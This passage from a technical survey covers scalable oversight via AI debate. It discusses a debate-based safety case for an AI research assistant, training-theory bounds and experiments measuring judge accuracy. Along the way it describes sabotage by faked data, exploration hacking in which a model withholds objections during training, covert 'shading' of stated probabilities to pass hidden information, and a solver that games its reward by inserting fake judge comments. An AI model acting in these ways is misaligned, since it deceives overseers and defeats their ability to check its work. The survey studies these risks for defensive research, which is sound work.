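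In the contract example, suppose the model imitates the tree correctly on 99.9 percent of its practice questions. If the tree asks certain rare questions 50 times as often as they appear among the practice questions, the model's error rate on the tree's questions could be as high as 5 percent. At that rate, about 50 of 1,000 leaves would be wrong without voting.

This is a coverage requirement, but it is easier to meet than the one for preference data, because the practice set has to cover only the questions, not good answers to them. The firm can add the subquestions its lawyers ask to the practice set and let the amplified system answer them. It can't do this for questions it doesn't foresee, such as those about a new kind of financial instrument. The model has never imitated the tree on those questions, so its answers may differ from the tree's.

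## From a theorem about a game to a trained and deployed model

The debate theorems describe players who already play well. A developer starts with a language model that has never played, trains it on a finite number of debates, and then gives it work in which a hidden mistake could do harm. The theorems apply to that model's work only if several further claims hold.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out these claims for one imagined deployment. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular way. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, such as car making, followed (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Buhl and colleagues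 call theirs a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they don't think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

Pfau, in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, describes the approach as a middle ground between testing a model and proving that it is safe. Researchers prove that a game's equilibrium is safe, then collect evidence that training has reached it. Tests alone can't cover every situation in advance, and proving that a large model obeys a specification on every input seems too hard.

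### A research assistant inside an AI company

In the sketch, an AI company uses a model slightly better than its staff to do AI research. One copy of the model answers researchers' questions and can't run code. Another works in a data center with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question, such as how a program that operates a computer should store its recent context. The model works for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labor, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center. Researchers may not ask questions that call for value judgments.

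Buhl and colleagues concentrate on the danger that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking data. They define honesty as giving correct answers, and their argument has four premises:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. A model that plays that well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays small after deployment.
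4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The second premise needs more than a debate theorem. A theorem can show that the model's answers match, up to small errors, those of a procedure M that works through every possible argument and counterargument and puts each line of debate to a simulated human judge. Whether M's answers are true depends on how well people judge and how faithfully the simulation copies them, and Buhl and colleagues expect this to be among the hardest parts to establish. M could also miss a shift in a word's meaning. A debater might use "robust" in one sense in one subclaim and another in the next, and a judge who sees only the last claim wouldn't notice. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover–estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind, does not.

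### The exploration guarantee

The first premise is about training. Reinforcement learning makes a model's winning arguments more likely, but it can't reinforce an argument that the model never tries. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) consider it possible that a sufficiently capable model would deliberately avoid some behavior in training to influence what it learns. In a debate, a critic might know a decisive objection and never raise it. The other side's false answers would then keep winning, and the training record would look normal.

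Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. This is practical because the developer only has to work out whether the model could have earned much more reward, without defining scheming or identifying the model's goals. The guarantee is of little use if the reward is faulty, because the untried strategies that earn more could be worse.

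Nobody knows how to get such a guarantee. One idea is to draw many answers from a trusted model and check whether the best one would have received a higher payoff. Another is to train a second model to predict the results of further exploration. In prover–estimator debate, the developer could also stop training Alice, the prover, while continuing to train Bob, the estimator, against her. If her payoff barely falls, that is some evidence that she was not exploiting gaps in his earlier play.

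That last test matters because a developer would also judge the training by Alice's payoff. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that her expected payoff falls below a known threshold when the models can't break their arguments into well-supported subclaims they know the answers to, so the payoff shows whether training has succeeded. But their soundness theorem guarantees only that some Bob would keep a dishonest Alice's payoff low. If training produced a weak Bob, or one that was holding back, Alice could lie and still earn a payoff that looks like success.

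### Training that never stops

The questions a model gets in deployment differ from its training questions, and the model might behave differently once it could tell that training was over. To support the third premise, Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training throughout deployment. Debates would continue about the model's answers and about individual actions in the data center ("is this the right next action?"), and the company would update the model frequently.

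They give a bound on the harm. Let D be the most damage that one decision can do, L the number of decisions between updates, T the total number of decisions, and ε′ the error rate of a model that plays the game nearly as well as possible. The total loss, compared with a fully aligned system, is then at most of the order

D·L·√T + D·ε′·T.

If D = 1, L = 10 and ε′ = 1 percent, then, ignoring constants, both terms are 10,000 after a million decisions, or 1 percent each of the worst possible loss. After 100 million decisions, the first term is only 0.1 percent of the worst possible loss, while the second is still 1 percent. Continued training therefore gradually reduces the average loss from adapting to new questions, but not the average loss from errors that debate fails to catch.

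The bound is useful only when D is small. If a single decision could ruin the company, a 1 percent error rate would be too high, and retraining afterwards would be too late. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes when no small number of decisions can do much damage, and isolating the data center is meant to make this setting low-stakes. The finished paper is the only thing that leaves the data center, so it gets an extra check. A separately trained copy of the model debates it several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues have only early ideas, such as generating many candidate actions and screening them by debate before the model takes one.

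### What a 1 percent error rate allows

For the fourth premise, suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in a run, each with a 1 percent chance of being bad, and effective sabotage requires 50 bad actions. The model would take ten bad actions on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of 50 would be practically zero.

However, an average error rate doesn't show where the errors fall. A model that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth also has an error rate of 1 percent. UK AISI raises this problem in its research agenda. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, but an advanced model might choose them strategically. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error, and they rely on frequent updates and resets to stop a model from stringing errors together. This works only for errors that debate catches, because the updates won't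 discourage a kind of bad action that the debates miss. A protocol with a worst-case guarantee, like the one that Li and colleagues published in 2026, would give a model fewer opportunities to choose its failures. Buhl and colleagues wrote their argument so that another protocol could replace prover–estimator debate.

A model can also do harm without making an error. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives an example from doubly-efficient debate, where a prover states a probability at each step and the judge tolerates tiny inaccuracies. The prover can shade its numbers slightly up or down to convey something the judge never asked about. Holland and colleagues show that the information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the verdict stays correct. They propose checking for persistent shading over a window of recent rounds, which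 limits this strategy but gives the verifier more work. Pfau describes a more everyday version, in which an assistant answers every question reasonably but systematically steers researchers away from a promising direction.

Some direct evidence comes from a similar setting. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when acting as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. Newer models have since replaced these four, and this kind of test can't rule out sabotage that a model would commit only on rare occasions.

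Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object to how AI researchers generally use safety cases. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one step. They think AI safety cases concentrate on whether a finished model shows problems at deployment. The debate sketch partly answers this objection, since its main evidence concerns how the company trained the model. But it starts from a model that has already been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text. What the model learned in that stage matters a great deal for the first premise.

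### A good answer that appears once in a million samples

Even if the model holds nothing back and the reward is always right, training can fail because good answers are too rare to find. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a lower bound on the search required. The learner in the paper can draw any number of new responses, rather than relying on a fixed dataset, and have each one scored by the true reward. It is therefore much better placed than a learner limited by the coverage of its preference data.

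The bound uses these quantities:

- π_ref is the base model, the one that reinforcement learning starts from.
- R is the largest possible reward, with rewards starting at 0.
- β is the strength of the KL penalty for moving away from π_ref.
- π*_β is the optimal policy, the one with the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty.
- C is the largest value of π*_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts x and responses y.

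C is large when the optimal policy often gives responses that the base model hardly ever gives. In the worst case, the number of responses the learner has to sample is at least about

min{C, exp(R/β)}.

The second term appears because the penalty limits the optimal policy to increasing a response's probability by at most a factor of exp(R/β). The exact theorem is a little weaker. It sets R = 1, has exp(1/(2β)) instead of exp(1/β), and requires a problem with at least about 1/β³ features.

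The proof uses one prompt and one hidden response that earns a high reward. Each policy corresponds to a direction in a space with d dimensions, one for every feature of a response, and the learner may sample from any policy. A policy is likely to produce the hidden response only if its direction nearly matches the right one. The learner can try one direction after another, but the number required grows exponentially with d. It can also sample from the base model until the response appears, which takes about C attempts. Its only other option is to have at least an eighth of all possible responses scored, and there are about 10⁴⁷ possible responses even at a length of ten tokens.

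Now suppose one answer to a prompt is worth 1, all others are worth 0, and the base model gives the good answer once in a million samples. With β = 0.03, the optimal policy gives it almost every time, so C is about a million. Since exp(1/(2β)) is about 17 million, C is the smaller term, and on the hardest problems of this kind no method can succeed with many fewer than a million samples. Repeatedly sampling from the base model is therefore close to the best method. It finds the answer with 63 percent probability after a million attempts and 95 percent after three million. At ten cents for a long draft, a million attempts cost $100,000. If the answer came up once in a trillion samples, a trillion attempts would cost $100 billion.

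A stronger penalty lowers the bound, but only by making the optimal policy give the good answer less often. With β = 0.1, that policy gives the good answer just 2 percent of the time, and C is about 21,600.

This limits what an exploration guarantee could show. A developer who sampled 10,000 answers from a trusted model to look for strategies that training had missed would have only a 1 percent chance of seeing one that comes up once in a million samples. If that strategy is the critic's only winning objection to a false answer, the trained critic never learns to make it, even though honesty still wins in the theorem.

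### What the lower bound leaves open

The bound applies to the number of samples drawn from the model, not the number of scores. Foster and colleagues stress that good coverage isn't needed to keep the number of scores low. An earlier method, XPO, needs a number of scores that grows with d²/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall, however large C is. Nobody knows how to run XPO efficiently, so Foster and colleagues designed SpannerSampling. It needs a similarly modest number of scores, and a number of samples that grows polynomially with C. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model but asks for scores only when the two responses differ in a way that earlier scores don't settle. For example, a lawyer would be asked to score a draft with an unfamiliar combination of clauses, but not another rewording of a familiar one.

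That helps human oversight, where a person's time usually costs more than a computer's. But the result isn't an ordinary trained model. Producing a single answer can take around C samples from the base model, so if C is a million, each answer can take around a million samples even after training. Foster and colleagues also prove that data-efficient methods that explore only with policies from the original class, and return one of those policies, can't in general run in polynomial time, even when C is small.

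All of these results concern models with fixed features, where only the final layer changes. The lower bound also assumes that the learner sees responses only by sampling whole ones. The learner can't look inside the network, study a good answer written by a person, or assemble an answer piece by piece. The last restriction matters a lot. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, show that when the base model does no better than chance, the number of scores needed to learn from finished answers can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. If the learner can check after every token whether the answer is right so far, the number grows only in proportion to the length.

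In the earlier example of a contract with 30 clauses and two possible wordings for each, a random draft is almost never fully right. But if somebody checks each clause as the model writes it, 60 checks are enough to try every wording. The debates about single actions in the safety case could provide this kind of feedback if judges can recognize a good step before they see where it leads.

### Training can lose an answer it once had

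Good coverage in the base model does not guarantee that training will succeed. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* constructs a problem in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. Even so, REINFORCE, the simple method that the popular algorithms PPO and GRPO build on, takes a number of steps that grows like exp(1/√ε), ignoring constants, to come within ε of the best reward. This exponential is about 22,000 for ε = 1 percent and about 10⁴³ for ε = 0.01 percent.

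Training changes a response's score in the network in proportion to how often the model already gives that response, so a common, fairly good response can pull ahead of a rarer, better one. The average reward rises throughout, but the best response becomes so rare that training gets almost no signal from it. The same thing happens with exact calculations instead of random samples, and with a KL penalty toward the base model. It can happen even if the model isn't trying to resist training.

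From outside, this looks like success, because the reward climbs and then stays level for a very long time. Buhl and colleagues would accept diminishing returns from training as evidence that the model has reached a local equilibrium, and this plateau would pass that test. At least for models with fixed features, the developer can avoid the problem by using a strong penalty and repeatedly resetting the penalty's reference point to the latest policy. Each stage of training then changes the policy only slightly, and the model doesn't lose the best response during training.

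The starting point also matters in experiments. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models that gave a target behavior negligible probability failed to learn it from a reward for complete success. On one competition mathematics problem, the unmodified model stalled near 10 percent correct, while a version first trained on the right derivation quickly reached about 85 percent. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. Trained models do better with a few attempts, but base models often catch up with many. Researchers still dispute this view, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite work on both sides. For an assistant that is supposed to do better research than its makers, it is safer to assume that the base model must already do such research occasionally, or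 at least get the individual steps right.

### Learning what a judge accepts

Unlike Foster and colleagues' learner, which receives the true reward, debaters receive only verdicts and have to find out what convinces the judge. Lechner and colleagues make this the central problem. In each round of their model, a question arrives, the proposer gives an answer, the proposer and a responder argue, and the judge delivers a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face, and nobody tells them the right answer. Even a perfect judge's verdict can mislead them, because a badly argued debate may lead to the wrong verdict. Lechner and colleagues measure learning by the total number of wrong answers the proposer gives.

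Winning is a poor goal for the responder. A proposer with the right answer and the right arguments beats any responder, so every responder strategy, even always helping the proposer, has the same worst case of losing every round. In one example, a responder that always helps leaves the proposer stuck on a wrong answer forever with probability 1/4.

Lechner and colleagues suggest regret as a better goal. The responder's regret is the number of rounds it lost but could have won. The number of wrong answers is then at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets, because whenever the proposer gives a wrong answer, one side loses a debate it could have won with better arguments or a better answer.

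Even regret can fail when each debater cares only about its own worst case. In another example, one question can come up repeatedly, and the verdict on it always reveals the right answer. The other questions are all new, and their answer is always no. To defend a "no", the proposer must also guess a bit (0 or 1), and if it guesses wrong, the responder can get the judge to reject the right answer. In the worst case, every proposer loses at least half of these debates. A proposer that also answers the recurring question at random forever has the same worst case, so it is optimal by this standard even though it gets that question wrong half the time. Two debaters that cooperate to reduce wrong answers give at most one wrong answer.

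Lechner and colleagues present this as a case where opposed debaters cannot learn, but their theorem supports only the narrower claim that opposed debaters can be optimal by the worst-case measure and still not learn. A proposer that remembered the verdict on the recurring question would score equally well on that measure and make only one mistake, even with the responder still opposing it. The example therefore counts against the measure more than against competition.

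They do suggest that training with cooperating debaters deserves more attention, but it would be hard to use in the safety case. Their cooperating debaters both aim to give right answers, and Buhl and colleagues can't assume that of the models they are trying to check. If both models preferred a false answer, neither would have a reason to expose it.

### What wrong verdicts cost

Human judges make mistakes, and each wrong verdict can lead the debaters to give many wrong answers. Lechner and colleagues prove this with a problem that debaters can learn with at most d wrong answers when the judge is perfect.

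With d = 10, the construction has 40 possible arguments. Either the right answer is no and the judge always says no, or the right answer is yes and exactly one of the 40 arguments gets the judge to say yes. The debaters can test two arguments per round, so they need 20 rounds to find the right answer. If they alternate between answering yes and no during those rounds, they give ten wrong answers. If the judge wrongly says no the first five times it should say yes, the debaters have to test every argument six times to be sure of the right answer. That takes 120 rounds and leads to 60 wrong answers, so each wrong verdict adds ten wrong answers.

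Lechner and colleagues also describe a strategy, based on majority votes, that cooperating debaters can use to limit the damage. When the judge makes k mistakes, the strategy gives at most 16kd wrong answers on average.

In the construction, the errors fall exactly on the rare verdicts that carry information. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, random errors don't average out. The same answer is right for every question, and three out of four possible exchanges of arguments lead the judge to it. With a perfect judge, debaters who argue at random and answer with the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. If the judge gives the wrong verdict in a random third of rounds, the right answer gets 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of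 the verdicts. The verdicts then carry no information, and the debaters are wrong half the time forever.

In this example, random errors cancel out when the error rate is below a third, because the majority still points to the truth. If a person labeled the answers directly, without a debate, the limit would be a half. So the expectation is reasonable for fairly accurate judges, but the limit can be lower with debate than with direct labeling. How much lower depends on how often a debate between imperfect players misleads a good judge.

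### Facts that an argument can't easily carry

Lechner and colleagues think an AI's advantage over people lies mainly in what it has learned, and they give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The general problem is extremely hard to compute, so if AlphaFold seems to solve it anyway, they think it has probably learned something about the proteins found in nature.

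If that is typical, the debate theorems, which show how a weak judge can check a long calculation, address the less common kind of advantage. The research assistant might recommend an experiment because of patterns in thousands of earlier results, much as the drafting model spots a risky clause. Buhl and colleagues list this as a possible flaw in their own case, since taste in research may be hard to defend by deduction. They point out that a protocol can stay safe by returning no answer when an argument isn't stable. The company's assistant would then fail to answer many of the questions where its judgment is most useful.

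## Experiments with real judges

The debate theorems assume a judge whose final verdict is right, debaters who play almost perfectly, and claims that split into pieces the judge can check. Researchers have often measured judges' accuracy, but they have only occasionally trained debaters and have hardly tested whether real claims split up this way.

Researchers need to know the right answers to score a judge. They therefore choose questions with an answer key and a judge who would often get them wrong alone, and hope that whatever helps this judge would also help an expert supervise superhuman work. Most researchers report average accuracy. If it rises, debate helped that judge with those debaters, but a few hundred debates can't establish soundness against every strategy.

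### Debate as a source of reward labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether debate helps a weak model decide which of a stronger model's answers to reward. The stronger model proposes a solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then agrees or disagrees with it, and both sides argue their positions. The weak model, as judge, sees the whole problem and the solution, and marks the solution right or wrong. The tasks are 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from example grids.

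The experiments used two main baselines. In one-sided advice, or consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. In the other, the judge sees only the problem and the solution. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70 percent of solutions were right, a judge that approved everything would be 70 percent accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.41.

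| Task | Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over one-sided advice (points of macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

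The small differences in the second and third rows could be due to chance. A simpler judge prompt cut the gain in the first row to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This is useful for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

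In those three pairs, the critic marked solutions more accurately than the judge did without help, and with the critic's help the judge scored within 3 points of the critic. In the other two pairs, the critic had no real advantage over the judge, and the judge was less careful when it had a critic. In the transcripts Elasky and colleagues reviewed, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one.

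Rebuttals after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference, so these tasks provide no evidence of the effect in the 2018 debate theorem, where extra moves let a weak judge settle harder problems. The critic seems to help more as a good second opinion would. It was not trained to win and was free to agree with the proposer, so the study tests the judge's accuracy with a fairly cooperative critic, not under optimal play.

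In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems and offered another explanation, that debate helps only judges above a minimum level of ability. This also fits the code results, where only the most capable of the three judges benefited. Five pairs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Stories the judge couldn't read

Debate's first clear successes came from tasks where the debaters had read something that the judge hadn't. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes an experiment that Michael and his colleagues published in 2023. They hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judges couldn't see the stories, but the debaters could show them verified quotations. Random guessing would have been right half the time. Judges were significantly more accurate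 with two debaters than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy when they heard two debaters.

Khan and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 with language models as the debaters. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. With a single adviser the trend reversed, but this comparison is flawed because the AI judge believed the adviser about 90 percent of the time.

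Debate helps less when judges can read the story themselves, which suggests that part of its advantage came from debaters finding the right quotation. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and compared debate both with a single adviser and with judges who answered alone. On mathematics, coding and logic problems, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate's gains over a single adviser were smaller, and it didn't consistently beat judges who answered alone.

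These experiments test how accurate judges are when they don't have the text. In the theorems, as in the contract example, the judge has the text but can't work through all of it.

### People who start with a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

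Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant increase. In a group that heard from a single adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change well within chance. These results are weaker evidence that debate works better than a single adviser, because the debate group started ten points lower and the two groups finished only nine points apart. With around 100 people per condition, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

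A judge who is right 57.6 percent of the time is far from the ideal judge in the theorems. If every verdict were independent and had the same chance of being right, the majority of about 230 verdicts would be right 99 percent of the time. But the average may include questions that most people get wrong, and on those, adding more votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. In small groups, a majority vote was right 62.5 percent of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3 percent of the time.

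Developers can't have a person judge every training debate, so they would need a model that judges at least as well as people do. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some model judges but not others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, although the fall was not statistically significant.

They also had panels of models discuss a debate, which is relevant to the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. A developer who simulates a jury with copies of one model may therefore reinforce the majority's mistakes.

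The debaters in this study followed prompts, argued for assigned sides and wrote at most 100 words per turn. Carro and colleagues did not test how a model trained specifically to persuade human judges would affect them.

### A verifier that keeps asking questions

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tried an informal version of an interactive proof with two untrained models. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. The verifier challenges the claim it finds most doubtful, and keeps challenging claims until it accepts or rejects the answer or runs out of turns. An answer counts as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

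They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers more fields and is harder.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Share accepted unchanged | Accuracy of those | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
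| Humanity's Last Exam | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers that Haiku accepted were less likely to be right than the others. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognized and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. The strongest pair still separated good answers from bad ones on the same exam, so the method fails when the verifier knows too little about the questions, not whenever they are hard.

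Sedoc and colleagues regard the reversed gap as a warning sign that requires no answer key, but calculating the gap requires knowing which answers are right. A firm using the method on a new kind of contract would see only which drafts the verifier accepted.

A simpler method did at least as well as questioning by Haiku on GPQA Diamond. Sonnet 4.6 answered each question eight times, and only unanimous answers were kept. These answers covered 72 percent of the questions and were right 91.5 percent of the time. The main advantage of questioning by Haiku was that it took only about three model calls per question instead of eight.

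The experiment tests whether a verifier's acceptance is informative when the prover gives its honest best answer, but it doesn't test soundness. Zhang and colleagues, from the same group, came closer to testing soundness in two further tests, where they told the prover to defend wrong answers. The verifier rejected most of these answers, but a prover told to defend a wrong answer is a weaker opponent than one trained to deceive that verifier.

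The paper also proves a guarantee for human verifiers who make mistakes. The person accepts a claim after enough passed checks and rejects it at the first failure. The theorem requires limits on how often a false claim can pass each check and how often the person does the check wrongly. Suppose a check done correctly exposes a false claim half the time, and the person gets 5 percent of checks wrong, independently each time. Seven checks would let through 0.8 percent of false claims, but they would also reject 30 percent of true ones. No people took part in the experiments, so the real error rates are still unknown.

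### A growing gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the overseen model pulls ahead. They had models play an overseer or its opponent in four games and gave them ratings like those of chess players. If the opponent's rating is D points higher, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

They then fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They used these lines to calculate the best result for nested oversight. In this scheme, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next, and the whole chain fails if any step fails.

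For a final model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they calculated these success rates:

| Game | The overseer has to | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

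A gap of 400 points means voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. The rates fall further as the overseen model gets stronger.

Debate's rate of 51.7 percent is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would win half of all debates. The other games have much lower rates, but random players almost never win them. The slopes of the lines are more encouraging. On one set of factual questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. On another set, greater capability made little difference for either judges or debaters.

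The experiment tested judge accuracy at different gaps, and the results were extended by calculation to untested chains. The opponents were prompted to deceive but not trained to do it well. A flat line for debaters may therefore mean that deception is hard, or only that these models had not been trained to do it.

Very weak judges may do better with less conflict. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two advisers work through their disagreements step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, it reports that the format beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for stronger ones. However, the two advisers could agree on a false answer, as could the cooperating debaters that Lechner and colleagues studied.

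### Debaters trained to win

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first gain in judge accuracy from training debaters. The debates were about stories that the judge couldn't read. Until 2026, there was little evidence about whether debate training improves the debater's own answers.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. In the baseline, the model earned rewards for convincing the judge that its solution was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which gained whatever reward the solver lost. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

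Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to add fake comments attributed to the judge or the critic, and by 60 percent of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 percent. The baseline reached 72.6 percent, and a model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3 percent. The two-point gain over the baseline is small, but the stability matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

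But this worked only with a limit on how much the critic could write. In early runs without one, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate. A solver with a right answer could no longer get it accepted, so completeness failed. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also leaves an honest critic little room to explain a subtle mistake. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues expect players trained by debate to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

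They also looked for signs that training had settled by matching solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other. Neither side clearly improved after about 40 percent of training. The solver and critic may have been near an equilibrium, or they may have stopped finding better strategies that exist. Buhl and colleagues want an exploration guarantee to rule out the second possibility, which these matches can't do.

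In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On 28 programming, logic and formal-proof questions, adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Using the critic's most effective attacks instead of ordinary ones brought no measurable further gain, although the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. Equilibrium theorems are about critics that attack as well as they can, but in this experiment ordinary critics were enough to improve accuracy.

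### Claims in pieces

In most of these debates, the judge ruled on a whole answer, not on one small piece left after repeatedly splitting a claim. The 2020 debates between people did use this recursive splitting, and obfuscated arguments first appeared there. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built what they describe as the first complete implementation of prover–estimator debate, the protocol designed to deal with such arguments. They trained language models on reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers. They report that the incentives were misaligned even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

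People also find it hard to judge part of an argument in isolation. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but they differed widely on individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. A lawyer who sees only two clauses of a long contract would have the same problem if a definition elsewhere changed their meaning.

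## How the assumptions compare, and which guarantee is easier to obtain

A firm choosing between these results needs to know what each one assumes and what goes wrong if an assumption fails. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a guarantee limits false acceptance against every prover or only an average error over a distribution of tasks. False acceptance is a failure of soundness, and false rejection is a failure of completeness. The table also lists the conditions on the task, the judge and the training.

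| Approach | Measured against | Inputs | The task | The judge | Training | If an assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic preference learning | Any policy the data covers well | Average over prompts | The reward class contains the true reward | Choices follow a hidden score | Finds the policy with the best worst-case value | Poor coverage: no promise. Wrong class: bad work can score well |
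| Debate, unlimited debaters | The verdict under optimal play | Every input | In PSPACE | Never misapplies its rule | Both sides play optimally | Either error, depending on who plays worse |
| Doubly-efficient debate | M^O, the full procedure with human answers | Every input | Debaters can write out the whole argument | Same answer every time, or fixed probabilities and a tolerant M | Both sides can predict the judge | Weak critic: false acceptance. Weak prover: false rejection |
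| Prover–estimator debate | Correct answers | Average over questions | Stable argument, few parts per step | Right about the last claim | Near equilibrium, with players of similar ability | Unstable argument: false rejection. Weak estimator: false acceptance |
| Li and colleagues' debate | Human judgment of the full argument | Every input | Stable, shallow argument | Same answer every time | Prover knows its subclaims, critic can find the weights | Unstable argument or noisy judge: false rejection |
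| Single-prover proofs | M^O | Every input where M is robust | A few wrong answers can't change the result, or the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Same answer every time | Prover can predict the judge | Not robust: false acceptance. Inconsistent judge: false rejection |
| Prover–verifier games | Labels of the training problems | Average over problems | A reliable check exists | A network trained on correct labels | Equilibrium with the verifier moving first | New trick: false acceptance |
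| Self-proving models | Mathematical correctness | Soundness: every input. Success: average | Has a proof system | A program proven sound | Model learns to find proofs | Unfamiliar input: false rejection |
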